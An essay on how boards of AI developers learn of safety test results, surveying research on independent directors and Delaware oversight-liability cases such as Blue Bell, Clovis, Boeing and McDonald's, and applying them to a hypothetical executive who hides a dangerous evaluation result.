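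Studies of ordinary companies give the argument mixed support. *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) examines boards where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards gave weaker strategic advice, as the theory predicts, but they monitored better. Excess executive pay was lower, the chief executive's job depended more on performance, and managers manipulated earnings less. For a safety committee, whose main job is monitoring, the better monitoring might outweigh the weaker advice.

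Companies can also become more open when their boards change. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, by Armstrong and co-authors, examines what happened when new regulations changed the make-up of boards. The results suggest that firms can alter their transparency to suit what a particular board needs to know. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that independent directors simply hear less, although a company's general transparency differs from what its chief executive says in private.

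The friendly-board argument also assumes that the chief executive controls the information. If directors also receive test results from someone else, the executive gains less by withholding them and may prefer to report bad news first, with an explanation, before directors hear it elsewhere. The argument is a good reason not to make a board tougher while leaving it with a single source, but it is a much weaker reason to keep directors friendly once they have a second.

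### What outside directors know

Researchers can't easily measure what directors know, but they can see how directors invest. In *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, Ravina and Sapienza used about 528,000 trades that US executives and directors at 10,654 companies had to report between 1986 and 2003. They reasoned that someone with inside knowledge should make more money trading the company's shares, so the difference between executives' and independent directors' returns gives a rough measure of the difference in what they know.

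When executives bought shares in their own company, the shares beat the market by 12.10% over the next 180 trading days. Purchases by independent directors of the same firms did only 2.12 percentage points worse. The independent directors also outperformed the market when they sold ahead of sharp price falls or corrections to the company's accounts, which suggests that they often knew of trouble before the public did.

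Directors fell further behind at some kinds of company. Ravina and Sapienza graded firms by the number of provisions restricting shareholders' rights. The gap disappeared in the best-governed group and was 6.10 points in the worst, though the pattern in between was uneven. It was also wide, at 4.91 points, among the companies with the most volatile share prices. Independent directors on the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, did better than other independent directors at the same firm, so regular access to detailed information seems to help.

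These figures cover only directors who trade, and at the average firm about half do in a given year. Some of the others may know a great deal but think it improper to trade on what they know. The same caution could also lower returns at well-governed companies, where executives, like directors, earned little from their trades.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, asked whether outside directors improve a company's results. Companies choose their own boards, so a struggling firm may bring in independent directors who then appear to have caused the struggle. To avoid this problem, the researchers used stock-exchange rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forced some US companies to add independent directors. They compared these companies with others that already complied, from 2000 to 2005.

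*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) describes how researchers estimated how hard it was to learn about each firm. They counted the financial analysts who followed it and measured how far the analysts' earnings forecasts differed from one another and from actual earnings. On average, adding independent directors had no significant effect on performance, but it had opposite effects at companies that were easy to learn about and companies that were hard to learn about.

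| Effect of a 10% increase in the share of independent directors | Return on assets | Market value relative to the cost of replacing assets | Annual stock return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of firms where information cost least | +1.3% | +8.1% | +3.8% |
| Quarter of firms where information cost most | −1.7% | −15.8% | −2.4% |

The design is strong because the law, rather than the company's own troubles, prompted the change. The measure of information cost is weaker. Tung notes that directors can see much that analysts can't, so a company that analysts find hard to understand may be clear to its board. Managers can also make analysts' work easier or harder through the guidance they give.

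Neither study applies to AI developers without some adjustment. Trading returns reflect knowledge of whatever moves a share price, chiefly a company's finances. Financial accounts follow common standards, and outside auditors check them every year. Safety evaluations have no equally settled standards, so a director might understand a developer's revenue well and its test results badly. The small average gap that Ravina and Sapienza found is therefore weak evidence that directors of AI companies know enough about safety. The wider gap at volatile firms is probably a better guide.

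The results in Duchin and colleagues' study are also financial. Directors who delayed a profitable release for good safety reasons might count as failures by those measures, so the losses at hard-to-understand companies don't show that outside directors make such companies less safe. But the study also found that independent directors are more valuable when they can easily learn about the firm, and this does apply to AI companies. Their work is secretive, technical and fast, which makes it hard for directors to learn about. An AI company that appoints more independent directors without giving them better access may benefit little.

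### Distortion without any strategy

An executive who wants the board to know everything can still leave it badly informed. For example, a tester might write that a model did well but seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A manager shortens this to "passed, with some doubt about realism", and the next summary has only "passed". Each edit is reasonable because the next reader has less time. But if four people summarise the result in turn, and each has an 80% chance of keeping the caveat, it reaches the directors only 41% of the time. Directors who see only the final summary cannot tell whether a caveat was dropped.

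Optimism is hard to spot when a board has only one source. People who lead a project usually believe in it, which is partly why they were chosen. An executive who sincerely expects engineers to fix a safeguard before the launch may describe it as nearly finished. Directors could correct for this if they knew how optimistic the executive tends to be, but they have no other forecast to compare with this one. A second opinion is useful mainly because it may differ from the first, which shows the board what to investigate. It is much less useful if both people got their facts from the same colleague, as happened with much of Ilya Sutskever's memo to OpenAI's directors.

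Directors also have biases of their own. Tung describes a study in which Hwang and Kim counted what chief executives of large US companies and their formally independent directors had in common from 1996 to 2005, such as a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry. If at least one member of an independent audit committee had such ties to the chief executive, the executive's bonus was on average $734,000 higher, in a sample where the average bonus was $2.6 million. The study covered bonuses rather than safety tests, but it suggests that directors more readily accept an account from someone like themselves. Boards of AI developers can't easily avoid this problem, because the people best able to question a test result often come from the same small field as the executives.

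Sending directors everything would give them too much to read. At two minutes a page, a 300-page file takes ten hours, and it may concern only one item on a long agenda. Directors could miss a worrying result deep in the file. Someone has to select what they see, and an executive who does this well helps the board, but the directors can't judge the selection unless someone other than that executive has seen the whole file.

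A single source can also be too busy to pass results on promptly. Chief executives have the least time to spare shortly before a major release, when new test results are most likely to matter. A result that arrives while the chief executive is travelling may not reach the board for a week, which is a long time when a release can follow a warning as quickly as Astra's did. If the board falls out with the chief executive or dismisses them, it loses its source when it has the most questions.

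## The legal duty of oversight and the cases that shaped it

Delaware law makes directors partly responsible for keeping themselves informed. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic. Claims against their directors normally start in the state's Court of Chancery, which has specialist judges and no juries, and can be appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court. Much of the modern law on oversight comes from cases involving an ice cream maker, a cancer drug developer and an aircraft manufacturer, in which judges had to work out what management knew and how much of it had reached the board.

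### Care, loyalty and bad faith

Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. A director breaches it only through gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law means something close to recklessness. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own.

The best-known case of directors breaching their duty of care is Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting. They had no documents about the deal at the meeting and relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent, which exposed them to damages far beyond what most could pay.

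The ruling alarmed directors and their insurers, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature let companies put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for a breach of the duty of care. These clauses are now common, but they can't cover disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who want damages from directors for poor oversight usually have to prove one or the other. The law firm Mayer Brown warns directors that such a clause is unlikely to protect them against an oversight claim.

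### The two branches of the duty

For decades, a Delaware board could defend itself by arguing that it did not know about misconduct at the company. In Graham v. Allis-Chalmers (1963), employees of an electrical equipment maker had fixed prices, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had no duty to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

Chancellor William Allen narrowed that defence in the Caremark case (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to resolve government claims, mainly over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors, and the two sides agreed to a settlement that required changes in how the company supervised its staff. Allen only had to decide whether the settlement was fair, and he approved it because he thought the shareholders would probably have lost. He also wrote that directors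 must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them timely and accurate information about the company's business and its compliance with the law.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in Stone v. Ritter (2006), which gave the duty of oversight its present form. Directors can breach it in two ways:

- They completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls. Lawyers call this an information-systems claim.
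- They have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a warning sign that it produced. Lawyers call this a red-flags claim.

Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. A clumsy reporting system or an honest misreading of a warning isn't enough. Stone also placed the duty of oversight within the duty of loyalty, so directors can be disloyal without gaining anything for themselves. The directors in that case won because their bank, AmSouth, had a compliance programme that reported to the board. AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, but the programme's failure to catch the problem didn't show bad faith by the directors.

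Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company rather than to people its products have hurt. The board normally decides whether a company sues, so the shareholders must first show that asking it to sue would be futile, for example because most directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. They need specific facts to show this before they can question witnesses. They usually get these facts through section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which gives shareholders a limited right to inspect company records.

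The directors then normally ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge must assume the shareholders' factual claims are true when deciding whether to do so. The leading rulings on Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing all came at this stage, so they establish what would count as a breach but not that the directors committed one.

### Blue Bell's listeria reports

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, inspected the company's records and sued in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. According to a case summary by VanHofwegen, he alleged that management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and that none had reached the board. The minutes of that year's board meetings contained no mention of the reports.

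The directors sometimes heard about food safety, but management chose what to tell them, and what they heard was favourable. After the company began recalling products in early 2015, the board held an emergency call and then left the response to management.

Blue Bell argued that it had plenty of safety systems, pointing to its manuals, government inspections of its plants, and managers' reports to the board on operations. The Court of Chancery found this sufficient and dismissed the case. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal in June 2019. Chief Justice Leo Strine, writing for the court, pointed out that the manuals and inspections informed management but not the board. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time on the board's agenda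 for it, and no rule requiring management to report bad results to the board.

At that stage, it was enough that the board had apparently made no effort to find out about the most important safety risk in a one-product business. Marchand didn't have to show that any director knew about the listeria. The parties settled in 2020 for $60 million.

OpenAI's independent directors were in a similar position when ChatGPT came out. Strine's opinion suggests that a board can easily remedy this by scheduling time to discuss safety evaluations and writing down which results management must send.

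### Clovis and the unconfirmed figures

Clovis Oncology's directors received far more information. The company had no products on the market, and its prospects depended largely on rociletinib, a lung-cancer drug competing with one from AstraZeneca to be approved first. *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Vice Chancellor Slights, 2019) describes a board that spent hours of its meetings on the drug's clinical trial. Its members included a Harvard medical professor who had led such trials.

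The most important figure was the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. Under the trial's protocol, the rules a company agrees with the regulator in advance, a patient counted only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage. The shareholders alleged that management also counted unconfirmed cases, and that the board's own papers clearly showed this.

| When | What the board's papers said | What Clovis published |
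|---|---|---|
| Summer 2014 | 58%, with patients still awaiting second and third scans; only 80% of unconfirmed responses were later confirmed | 58% |
| Autumn 2014 | 63%, compared with a confirmed 70% for the rival; one slide carried the label "Unconfirmed" | 67% |
| December 2014 to February 2015 | Below 60% by mid-March, possibly below 50% | An annual report, signed by the directors, that repeated the earlier figures |
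| April 2015 | Between 37.1% and 53.3%, depending on the group of patients | 59%, in a medical journal the next day |
| Autumn 2015 | 46%, labelled as a mix of confirmed and unconfirmed | 60% |

In July 2015, Clovis's management received final data that put its drug's response rate at 42%. A week later, the company raised more than $316 million from investors with a prospectus that gave the rate as 60%, and every director signed the document. In November, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had insisted on counting only confirmed responses, Clovis announced that the true rate might be as low as 28%. Its shares fell 70%, and it later abandoned the drug.

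Slights thought the information-systems claim had little chance, because a board committee was responsible for compliance and the directors reviewed detailed trial data at every meeting. But he let the red-flags claim go ahead. He wrote that the slides should at least have prompted questions, and that directors with this much expertise could be expected to know the difference between a confirmed and an unconfirmed response. The directors disputed that the protocol required confirmation, and Slights left that dispute for later.

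His ruling didn't decide whether anyone owed damages, and he warned that the shareholders would find it hard to prove that poor oversight had caused the loss, since the drug may not have worked. By then Clovis had already settled one investor lawsuit for $142 million in cash and shares, and had agreed to pay a $20 million penalty in a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

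In this case the caveat reached the board, but the directors allegedly did not ask about it. An AI company's board could also fail to ask about the caveat in a result such as "passed, though the model may have recognised the test". The board was also slow to hear about more serious problems with the trial. A research associate reported breaches of the protocol to senior management in August 2015, and a month later management had counted 238 deviations. The directors learned of several of them in December.

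### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing's analysis had found that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to such a malfunction could lose the aircraft. Employees had also complained to managers about safety on the production line.

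The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no way of hearing about any of this. None of its committees was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. A group of managers and engineers reviewed safety problems but had no link to the board. Management reported to directors mainly on production, sales and costs, and mentioned safety when it saw a reason to.

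The board was slow to change this after the first crash. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, wrote to the directors about a week later, and they held their first call about the crash, with optional attendance, in late November. The board accepted management's view that the aircraft was safe and focused much of its attention on bad publicity and delivery schedules. It did not seriously consider grounding the fleet until after the second crash.

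In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed claims under both branches to proceed against the directors. She found that neither occasional reports at management's discretion nor Boeing's dealings with the aviation regulator amounted to a board-level oversight system. The first crash was a red flag that the board had treated largely as a public relations problem. One director, David Calhoun, later told journalists that the board had acted promptly, but the shareholders said the records contradicted him. Zurn reasoned that a false account of good oversight suggests the directors knew what good oversight would have looked like.

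Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The company also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to create an ombudsperson role to hear employees' concerns.

### What officers must tell the board

Boards can set up reporting systems, but officers have to supply the information. Two Delaware cases concern officers who kept important information from their directors.

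David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders alleged that sexual harassment flourished in those years, that his department ignored complaints and that employees feared retaliation for complaining. Workers made the problem public by filing coordinated complaints with a federal agency and then walking out in 30 cities. Complaints were supposed to go through Fairhurst's department, but he had allegedly harassed employees himself, which gave him a personal reason to block them. He didn't report the wider problem to the directors.

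*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Because officers work full-time and see problems first, they must try in good faith to collect the information the board will need, and they must deal with red flags or report them upward. Like directors, they are liable only for bad faith.

The duty generally covers an officer's own area. The law firm Goodwin (2023) notes that a chief executive's area is the whole company. An AI developer's head of safety would therefore have to report an alarming test result, while its head of sales normally would not. But Laster added that any officer might have to report a sufficiently prominent red flag, and that no officer who receives credible evidence of lawbreaking may ignore it because it falls outside their area.

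Some lawyers thought Laster had gone too far. In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), Bainbridge called the extension "arguably unprecedented" and complained that Laster had rewritten the shareholders' case, which accused Fairhurst of breaching his duty of care. The objection about precedent has some force, but Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the same court has since accepted the duty. In Segway v. Cai (2023), she applied it to a former president of the company, though she dismissed the claim because it concerned ordinary business problems and showed no bad faith.

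The claim against Fairhurst also failed. The shareholders had argued that the McDonald's directors couldn't fairly decide whether to sue Fairhurst while they faced closely related claims themselves. On March 1, 2023, Laster dismissed the case against the directors because the shareholders hadn't adequately alleged that the directors acted in bad faith, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Laster explained in a separate *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) that the shareholders' argument no longer held without those claims, which returned the decision whether to sue Fairhurst to the board.

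An officer who keeps directors ignorant may thus help shield them from liability, and those directors then keep control over whether the company sues the officer. In practice, the strength of the officer's duty to report upward depends on the board's willingness to enforce it by suing or, more simply, dismissing the officer.

In the other case, City of Fort Myers v. Haley (2020), John Haley, the chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson, was negotiating its merger with the insurance broker Willis. An investor on Willis's side discussed with him a plan that could pay him about five times as much to run the merged company. Haley didn't tell his board. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it because a reasonable director could have considered the pay proposal significant in evaluating the deal. The Delaware suit later settled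 for $15 million, alongside a $75 million settlement in federal court.

The test in Haley is whether the directors would have found the information important, whatever the executive thought of it. The ruling is narrower than a duty to tell the board everything, since Haley had concealed a personal interest in the deal. A chief executive would be in much the same position if they asked the board to approve a model's release without mentioning that their large bonus depended on it. If the executive disclosed the bonus but withheld a bad test result, the shareholders would have to argue by analogy to Haley or rely on the McDonald's ruling.

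### When directors may rely on reports

Delaware law doesn't require directors to check everything themselves. Under Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law, they are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers good-faith reliance on outside experts, provided that the expert was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence.

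Directors can rely on what a chief executive tells them if they have no reason to doubt it, and the executive is responsible if it is false. The same applies if an officer neglects a whole area and the board has no reason to know.

The protection fails when directors have reason to doubt what they are told. Slights refused to let the Clovis directors use it to end the case early, because their own slides cast doubt on management's statements and the race with AstraZeneca gave management a motive to exaggerate. The protection also failed in Van Gorkom, where the court held that the chief executive's talk didn't qualify as a report because he knew too little about the terms of the deal. Directors also can't claim to have relied on a report they never read or heard.

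Helen Toner said that OpenAI's directors had stopped believing their chief executive. Directors of a Delaware company in that position would be unwise to approve a release on the chief executive's word alone, and a record that they had checked with someone else would help them in court.

Directors can usually rely on the conclusions of a respected outside laboratory that has tested a model. But if they know that management cut the laboratory's time or narrowed the questions it could ask, good-faith reliance becomes harder to defend, because the laboratory never examined what the board wants to know. The reliance rule therefore protects directors more when they know less about how the testing was limited. The information-systems branch partly corrects for this, since a board that arranges not to receive reports has none to rely on.

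### Why shareholders rarely win

In Caremark, Allen called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, a phrase judges have repeated ever since. For more than two decades, they dismissed nearly all such claims before any evidence came out. More survived after Marchand. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* lists five Chancery decisions between October 2019 and September 2021, from Clovis to Boeing, in which at least part of the oversight claim went ahead. Plaintiffs who survive a motion to dismiss are still far from winning, and their cases usually settle.

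Shareholders' main obstacle is proving bad faith, because they have to show what directors knew and intended using only the records the company has handed over so far. Almost every large company has some reporting system, so the information-systems branch applies mostly to boards that entirely ignored one vital subject. A red-flags claim requires a warning that reached the directors, and a board that responds badly but sincerely to a warning usually avoids liability.

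Judges have deliberately kept the standard for liability high, because after a disaster it is easy to find a document that seems to predict it, and capable people might refuse to serve on boards if every missed warning could cost them their savings. Slights also explained that courts are more likely to find a breach when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk that went wrong. But Mayer Brown reads the ruling on McDonald's directors as extending the duty to all kinds of risk, so it is uncertain how courts would treat AI risks that don't involve breaking the law.

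A shareholder lawsuit over Meta came close to a full judgment in 2025. The shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers of letting the company violate a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission on users' privacy, and sought about $8 billion. The trial opened in the Court of Chancery in July, but the parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg had testified. The settlement was worth $190 million, which is large for such cases, but it meant the court never ruled on what the directors had known.

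In March 2025 Delaware also made it harder for shareholders to get the facts. It amended section 220 so that they can generally inspect only formal records, such as minutes and the papers that directors received in connection with board decisions. Shareholders mostly can't get emails and internal reports unless the company failed to keep the formal records or they can meet a demanding test. Marchand's case might have survived this change, because its strongest evidence was what the minutes left out. A case that depended on a safety team's messages to management would be much harder to start.

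### Paperwork or safety

Critics of oversight liability object that it leads companies to produce documents instead of safer products. Lawyers' advice partly supports this objection. After the Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) told its readers that overseeing vital safety risks was important, and that documenting the effort in a form they could show to shareholders was "perhaps even more important for litigation purposes". A board that focused only on documentation could hold a quarterly safety session, keep careful minutes and learn nothing from it. Liability for ignoring red flags might even discourage managers from writing down bad news or directors from asking for it.

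The paperwork changes what people in the company have to do. If safety is on the agenda every quarter, somebody has to prepare a report, and that person can be held responsible for deliberately leaving out a known bad result. The report also gives directors an occasion to ask questions without seeming to accuse anyone. Once the minutes record an answer, neither side can later say that the subject never came up. Blue Bell's board had no regular agenda item on safety, and a standing item on listeria would probably have brought at least one of the ten reports to its attention. Clovis also shows that extensive records don't protect directors by themselves, since the documents that proved the board was paying attention were also used against its members.

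Boeing is a harder case for defenders of the duty. Its board created an aerospace safety committee in 2019 and accepted further changes in the settlement. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. One accident can't show whether the reforms helped, since there might have been more without them. But the missing bolts were a factory-floor failure, several levels below what a board committee normally sees. A committee could catch such a problem only if someone who knew about it had a dependable way to report it.

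## How far the duty reaches at AI developers

Boeing's shareholders sued its directors and officers again, this time over the missing bolts, alleging that the board had ignored dozens of red flags about suppliers, inexperienced workers and weak quality control. Justice Morgan Zurn, who had let the 737 MAX claims proceed five years earlier, dismissed the case on August 13, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). The shareholders had devoted 95 pages of their complaint to routine reports and presentations to the board, which helped to show that Boeing now had a working reporting system. Zurn held that the directors had used their judgment about the risks in those reports.

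She also wrote that directors have discretion over how to manage business risks but may not disobey clear legal obligations. This distinction is the main obstacle to holding an AI developer's directors responsible for a dangerous model, because releasing one might not break any law.

### Business risk and lawbreaking

The Court of Chancery applied the same distinction in 2009, after Citigroup had lost billions of dollars on securities backed by risky mortgages. Shareholders argued that the directors had ignored signs of a collapsing housing market. The court dismissed the oversight claim because buying those securities was a business decision that turned out badly. Companies exist to take risks, and holding directors liable for risks that fail would discourage them from taking any.

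The closest precedent for an ignored safety evaluation is probably the case of SolarWinds, a software company. Russian hackers hid malicious code in one of its products, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Shareholders alleged that the board had never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the company disclosed the attack. One of its committees had received a single briefing. In 2022 Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was vital to the company and thought its reporting poor, but he dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law or that the directors acted in bad faith. An AI company's board that hears about safety tests once a year could point to this ruling in its defence.

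Glasscock didn't rule out that shareholders might win an oversight claim over a business risk. But they would need a much clearer case of bad faith than SolarWinds, where the facts were already bad.

### How a test result could become a legal matter

Since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that ignores one of its own thresholds may therefore be breaking the law, whereas before it was only breaking a promise. Its directors can't defend breaking the law as a reasonable business risk, even if the fine is much smaller than the profit from an early launch. They also need some way of learning whether the company is complying, just as a bank's directors need to know whether staff report suspicious transactions.

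This argument depends heavily on how the company wrote its framework. If the thresholds are vague, shareholders will struggle to show that a model crossed one. If the framework lets the chief executive reject the safety panel's advice, as OpenAI's 2025 version does, releasing a model against that advice may still comply with the framework. An executive who hides a result from the board may also be complying if the framework doesn't require anyone to report it to them.

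Many boards also have little settled law to judge themselves by. Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* contrasts AI regulation, which is fractured and lags behind the technology, with accounting rules. Listed companies must have an audit committee with a charter and independent members, so directors who meet those requirements can reasonably expect to avoid a finding of utter failure. Directors of AI developers have no comparable list of requirements for safety tests.

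Shareholders could argue instead that safety is "mission critical". The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), following the Blue Bell ruling, uses this term for a risk so central to the business that the board must oversee it directly. The argument fits a company that sells little besides AI models. It fits Anthropic especially well, because the company's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI as its purpose. Alphabet and Microsoft have many other businesses, so their directors could more easily argue that AI safety is one serious risk among several.

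But *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, points out that Delaware's judges have not said how to tell which risks are mission critical. The paper's own list of likely examples starts with compliance with laws that govern the core business, which brings the argument back to statutes. SolarWinds also shows that a board can neglect a mission-critical risk and still avoid liability. Courts expect directors to pay more attention to these risks, but shareholders still have to prove bad faith.

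Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* offers a way to prove bad faith against companies that build AI systems able to improve themselves. Monitoring such systems is expensive, and few people are qualified to do it, so a company that goes without monitoring has deliberately chosen to save money. That choice makes bad faith easier to establish than carelessness would. But management may have made the choice without telling the directors, and courts usually protect decisions about costs. The argument would be strongest against directors who approved the savings after someone had explained the danger to them.

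Matera (2026) argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that courts examine the directors' process rather than the technology, so a judge hearing any of these claims would not need to decide whether a safety test was well designed. Courts ask whether directors made a sustained effort to understand how the company monitors its risks and whether anyone periodically checked that the monitoring worked. This helps shareholders, who don't have to win a scientific argument about a model's abilities, but also directors who followed a good process and were still badly wrong about a model.

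### When an executive omits a test result

Suppose a Delaware company whose only important product is an AI model tests its next version. The new version is good enough at breaking into computer systems to cross a threshold in the company's safety framework, which requires stronger safeguards before release. The head of safety tells the chief executive. A competitor is about to launch, so the chief executive deletes the result from the papers for the next board meeting, and the directors read only that testing is complete. The company releases the model without the safeguards, and criminals use it to shut down a chain of hospitals. The company pays large settlements and its shares fall.

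The chief executive is the most exposed to liability. The McDonald's ruling requires officers to report red flags to the board, and in January 2026 the Court of Chancery treated concealment by a chief executive as a breach of loyalty in its own right. In that case, shareholders of eXp World Holdings, a real estate company, alleged that two leading agents had drugged and assaulted colleagues for years. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026), they accused the chief executive of knowingly concealing credible reports of the assaults, and Chancellor McCormick let the claim proceed. The chief executive also allegedly earned money from the agents' sales, which would have given him a personal motive. A chief executive who hid a test result to protect a launch bonus would be in a similar position.

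The executive in the example might reply that the result was uncertain, or that the existing safeguards looked good enough. If a judge believed this, the claim of bad faith would fail, but the shareholders could still allege a breach of the duty of care. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for gross negligence both when shareholders sue for their own losses and when they sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Companies can excuse officers only in the first kind of suit. The executive could therefore have to pay damages in a derivative suit for a grossly negligent omission, while a director with this protection would not.

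Whether the directors breached their duty depends on what they had done before the meeting and what else they had heard.

| The board's situation | Likely outcome for the directors |
|---|---|
| It had no committee, agenda item or reporting rule for safety tests | An information-systems claim might survive, as at Blue Bell, especially if the release also broke the law |
| It had a safety committee and a rule that such results must reach it, which the chief executive broke | Both claims probably fail, because the board had a system and received no warning from it |
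| It had the same committee and rule, and an employee also told the directors about the result, but they did nothing | A red-flags claim is possible if the warning was clear |
| It saw the result and approved the release after discussing it | The business judgment probably protects them, unless they knew that the release was illegal |

A board that never learned of the result would therefore be liable under oversight law only if it had made almost no effort to learn of such results. Some boards may still be making that little effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of twelve developers, and nine scored 10% or less on this measure. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25% because its board received reports on models' abilities and safeguards but had no committee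 for them. It has since set one up, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The scores are based on what companies have published, and a board may do more than its company's framework describes.

Shareholders would also have to show that the omission caused the loss. The chief executive could argue that the directors would have approved the release anyway, or that the criminals would have used a competitor's model. Evidence that the board had delayed earlier releases over similar results would help shareholders rebut the first argument.

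Shareholders first need permission to sue on the company's behalf. In the eXp case they got it by showing that at least half the directors either faced a substantial likelihood of liability or lacked independence. Directors whom the chief executive deceived would probably keep the power to decide whether to sue, as McDonald's directors did, and they might prefer the executive's quiet resignation to a trial that examines how easily they were deceived.

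The hospitals can't bring an oversight claim, but they could sue the company for negligence, and their lawyers might then get the internal emails that shareholders find hard to obtain.

### What shareholders can find out

Minutes and board papers are the usual evidence of what directors knew. Since Delaware amended section 220 in 2025, shareholders can seldom get anything else before suing. They can inspect only those board papers given to directors "in connection with actions taken" by the board. A shareholder must describe the purpose of the request and the records wanted with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

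In the example, these records would include papers stating that testing was complete and minutes showing that the directors read them, so the board would look attentive. The deleted result would be in the test team's files. A judge can order the company to produce those files only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary. This is hard to prove about a document the shareholder doesn't know exists. Shareholders would probably depend on an employee, a journalist or a regulator to reveal the result first.

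The phrase "actions taken" could also cause a problem when a board hears about a model without voting on anything, as may happen at OpenAI, where the chief executive or a designee decides on releases. A company could argue that slides from such a briefing fall outside the list because the board took no action on them. If courts accepted this, a company could keep more from its shareholders by informing directors about releases than by seeking their approval.

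If a company has no minutes, judges can order it to produce the functional equivalent, which might include directors' emails. Good records can weaken the case of the shareholders who obtain them. Boeing shareholders obtained 95 pages that became evidence that the board had been paying attention.

### How legal form changes who can sue

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, explains that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit. The hospitals in the example would be among those affected, but they couldn't sue to enforce this duty. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can do so. If the company's shares are listed, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of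 stock, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported for Anthropic, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so listing its shares lowers the threshold to $2 million and makes it possible for many more investors to sue.

Plaintiffs would still find it hard to win. Directors satisfy the statute if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. A board that never saw a test result has a weak claim to have been informed. But unless the charter says otherwise, directors without a conflict don't act in bad faith merely by failing to balance these interests, so a standard charter clause protects them from damages. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

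The 2% rule applies only to suits over how directors balance interests. On the statute's wording, an investor with a single share in a public benefit corporation could still bring an ordinary oversight claim. Public benefit status mainly helps directors who delay a profitable release for safety reasons, since it gives them a legal reason to accept lower profits.

Nonprofits have no shareholders, so attorneys general are the main check on their directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the OpenAI Foundation and can demand internal documents that an investor would never see. But they have many other duties and may hesitate to act against a large employer. Elon Musk, a former donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose in court and lost because he sued too late. Even a win would have settled little about safety, since the judge had said that it was "not a trial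 on the safety risks of AI" (Verfassungsblog, 2026). As a shareholder in OpenAI's commercial arm, the Foundation could also sue that company's directors, but some people sit on both boards and would be suing themselves.

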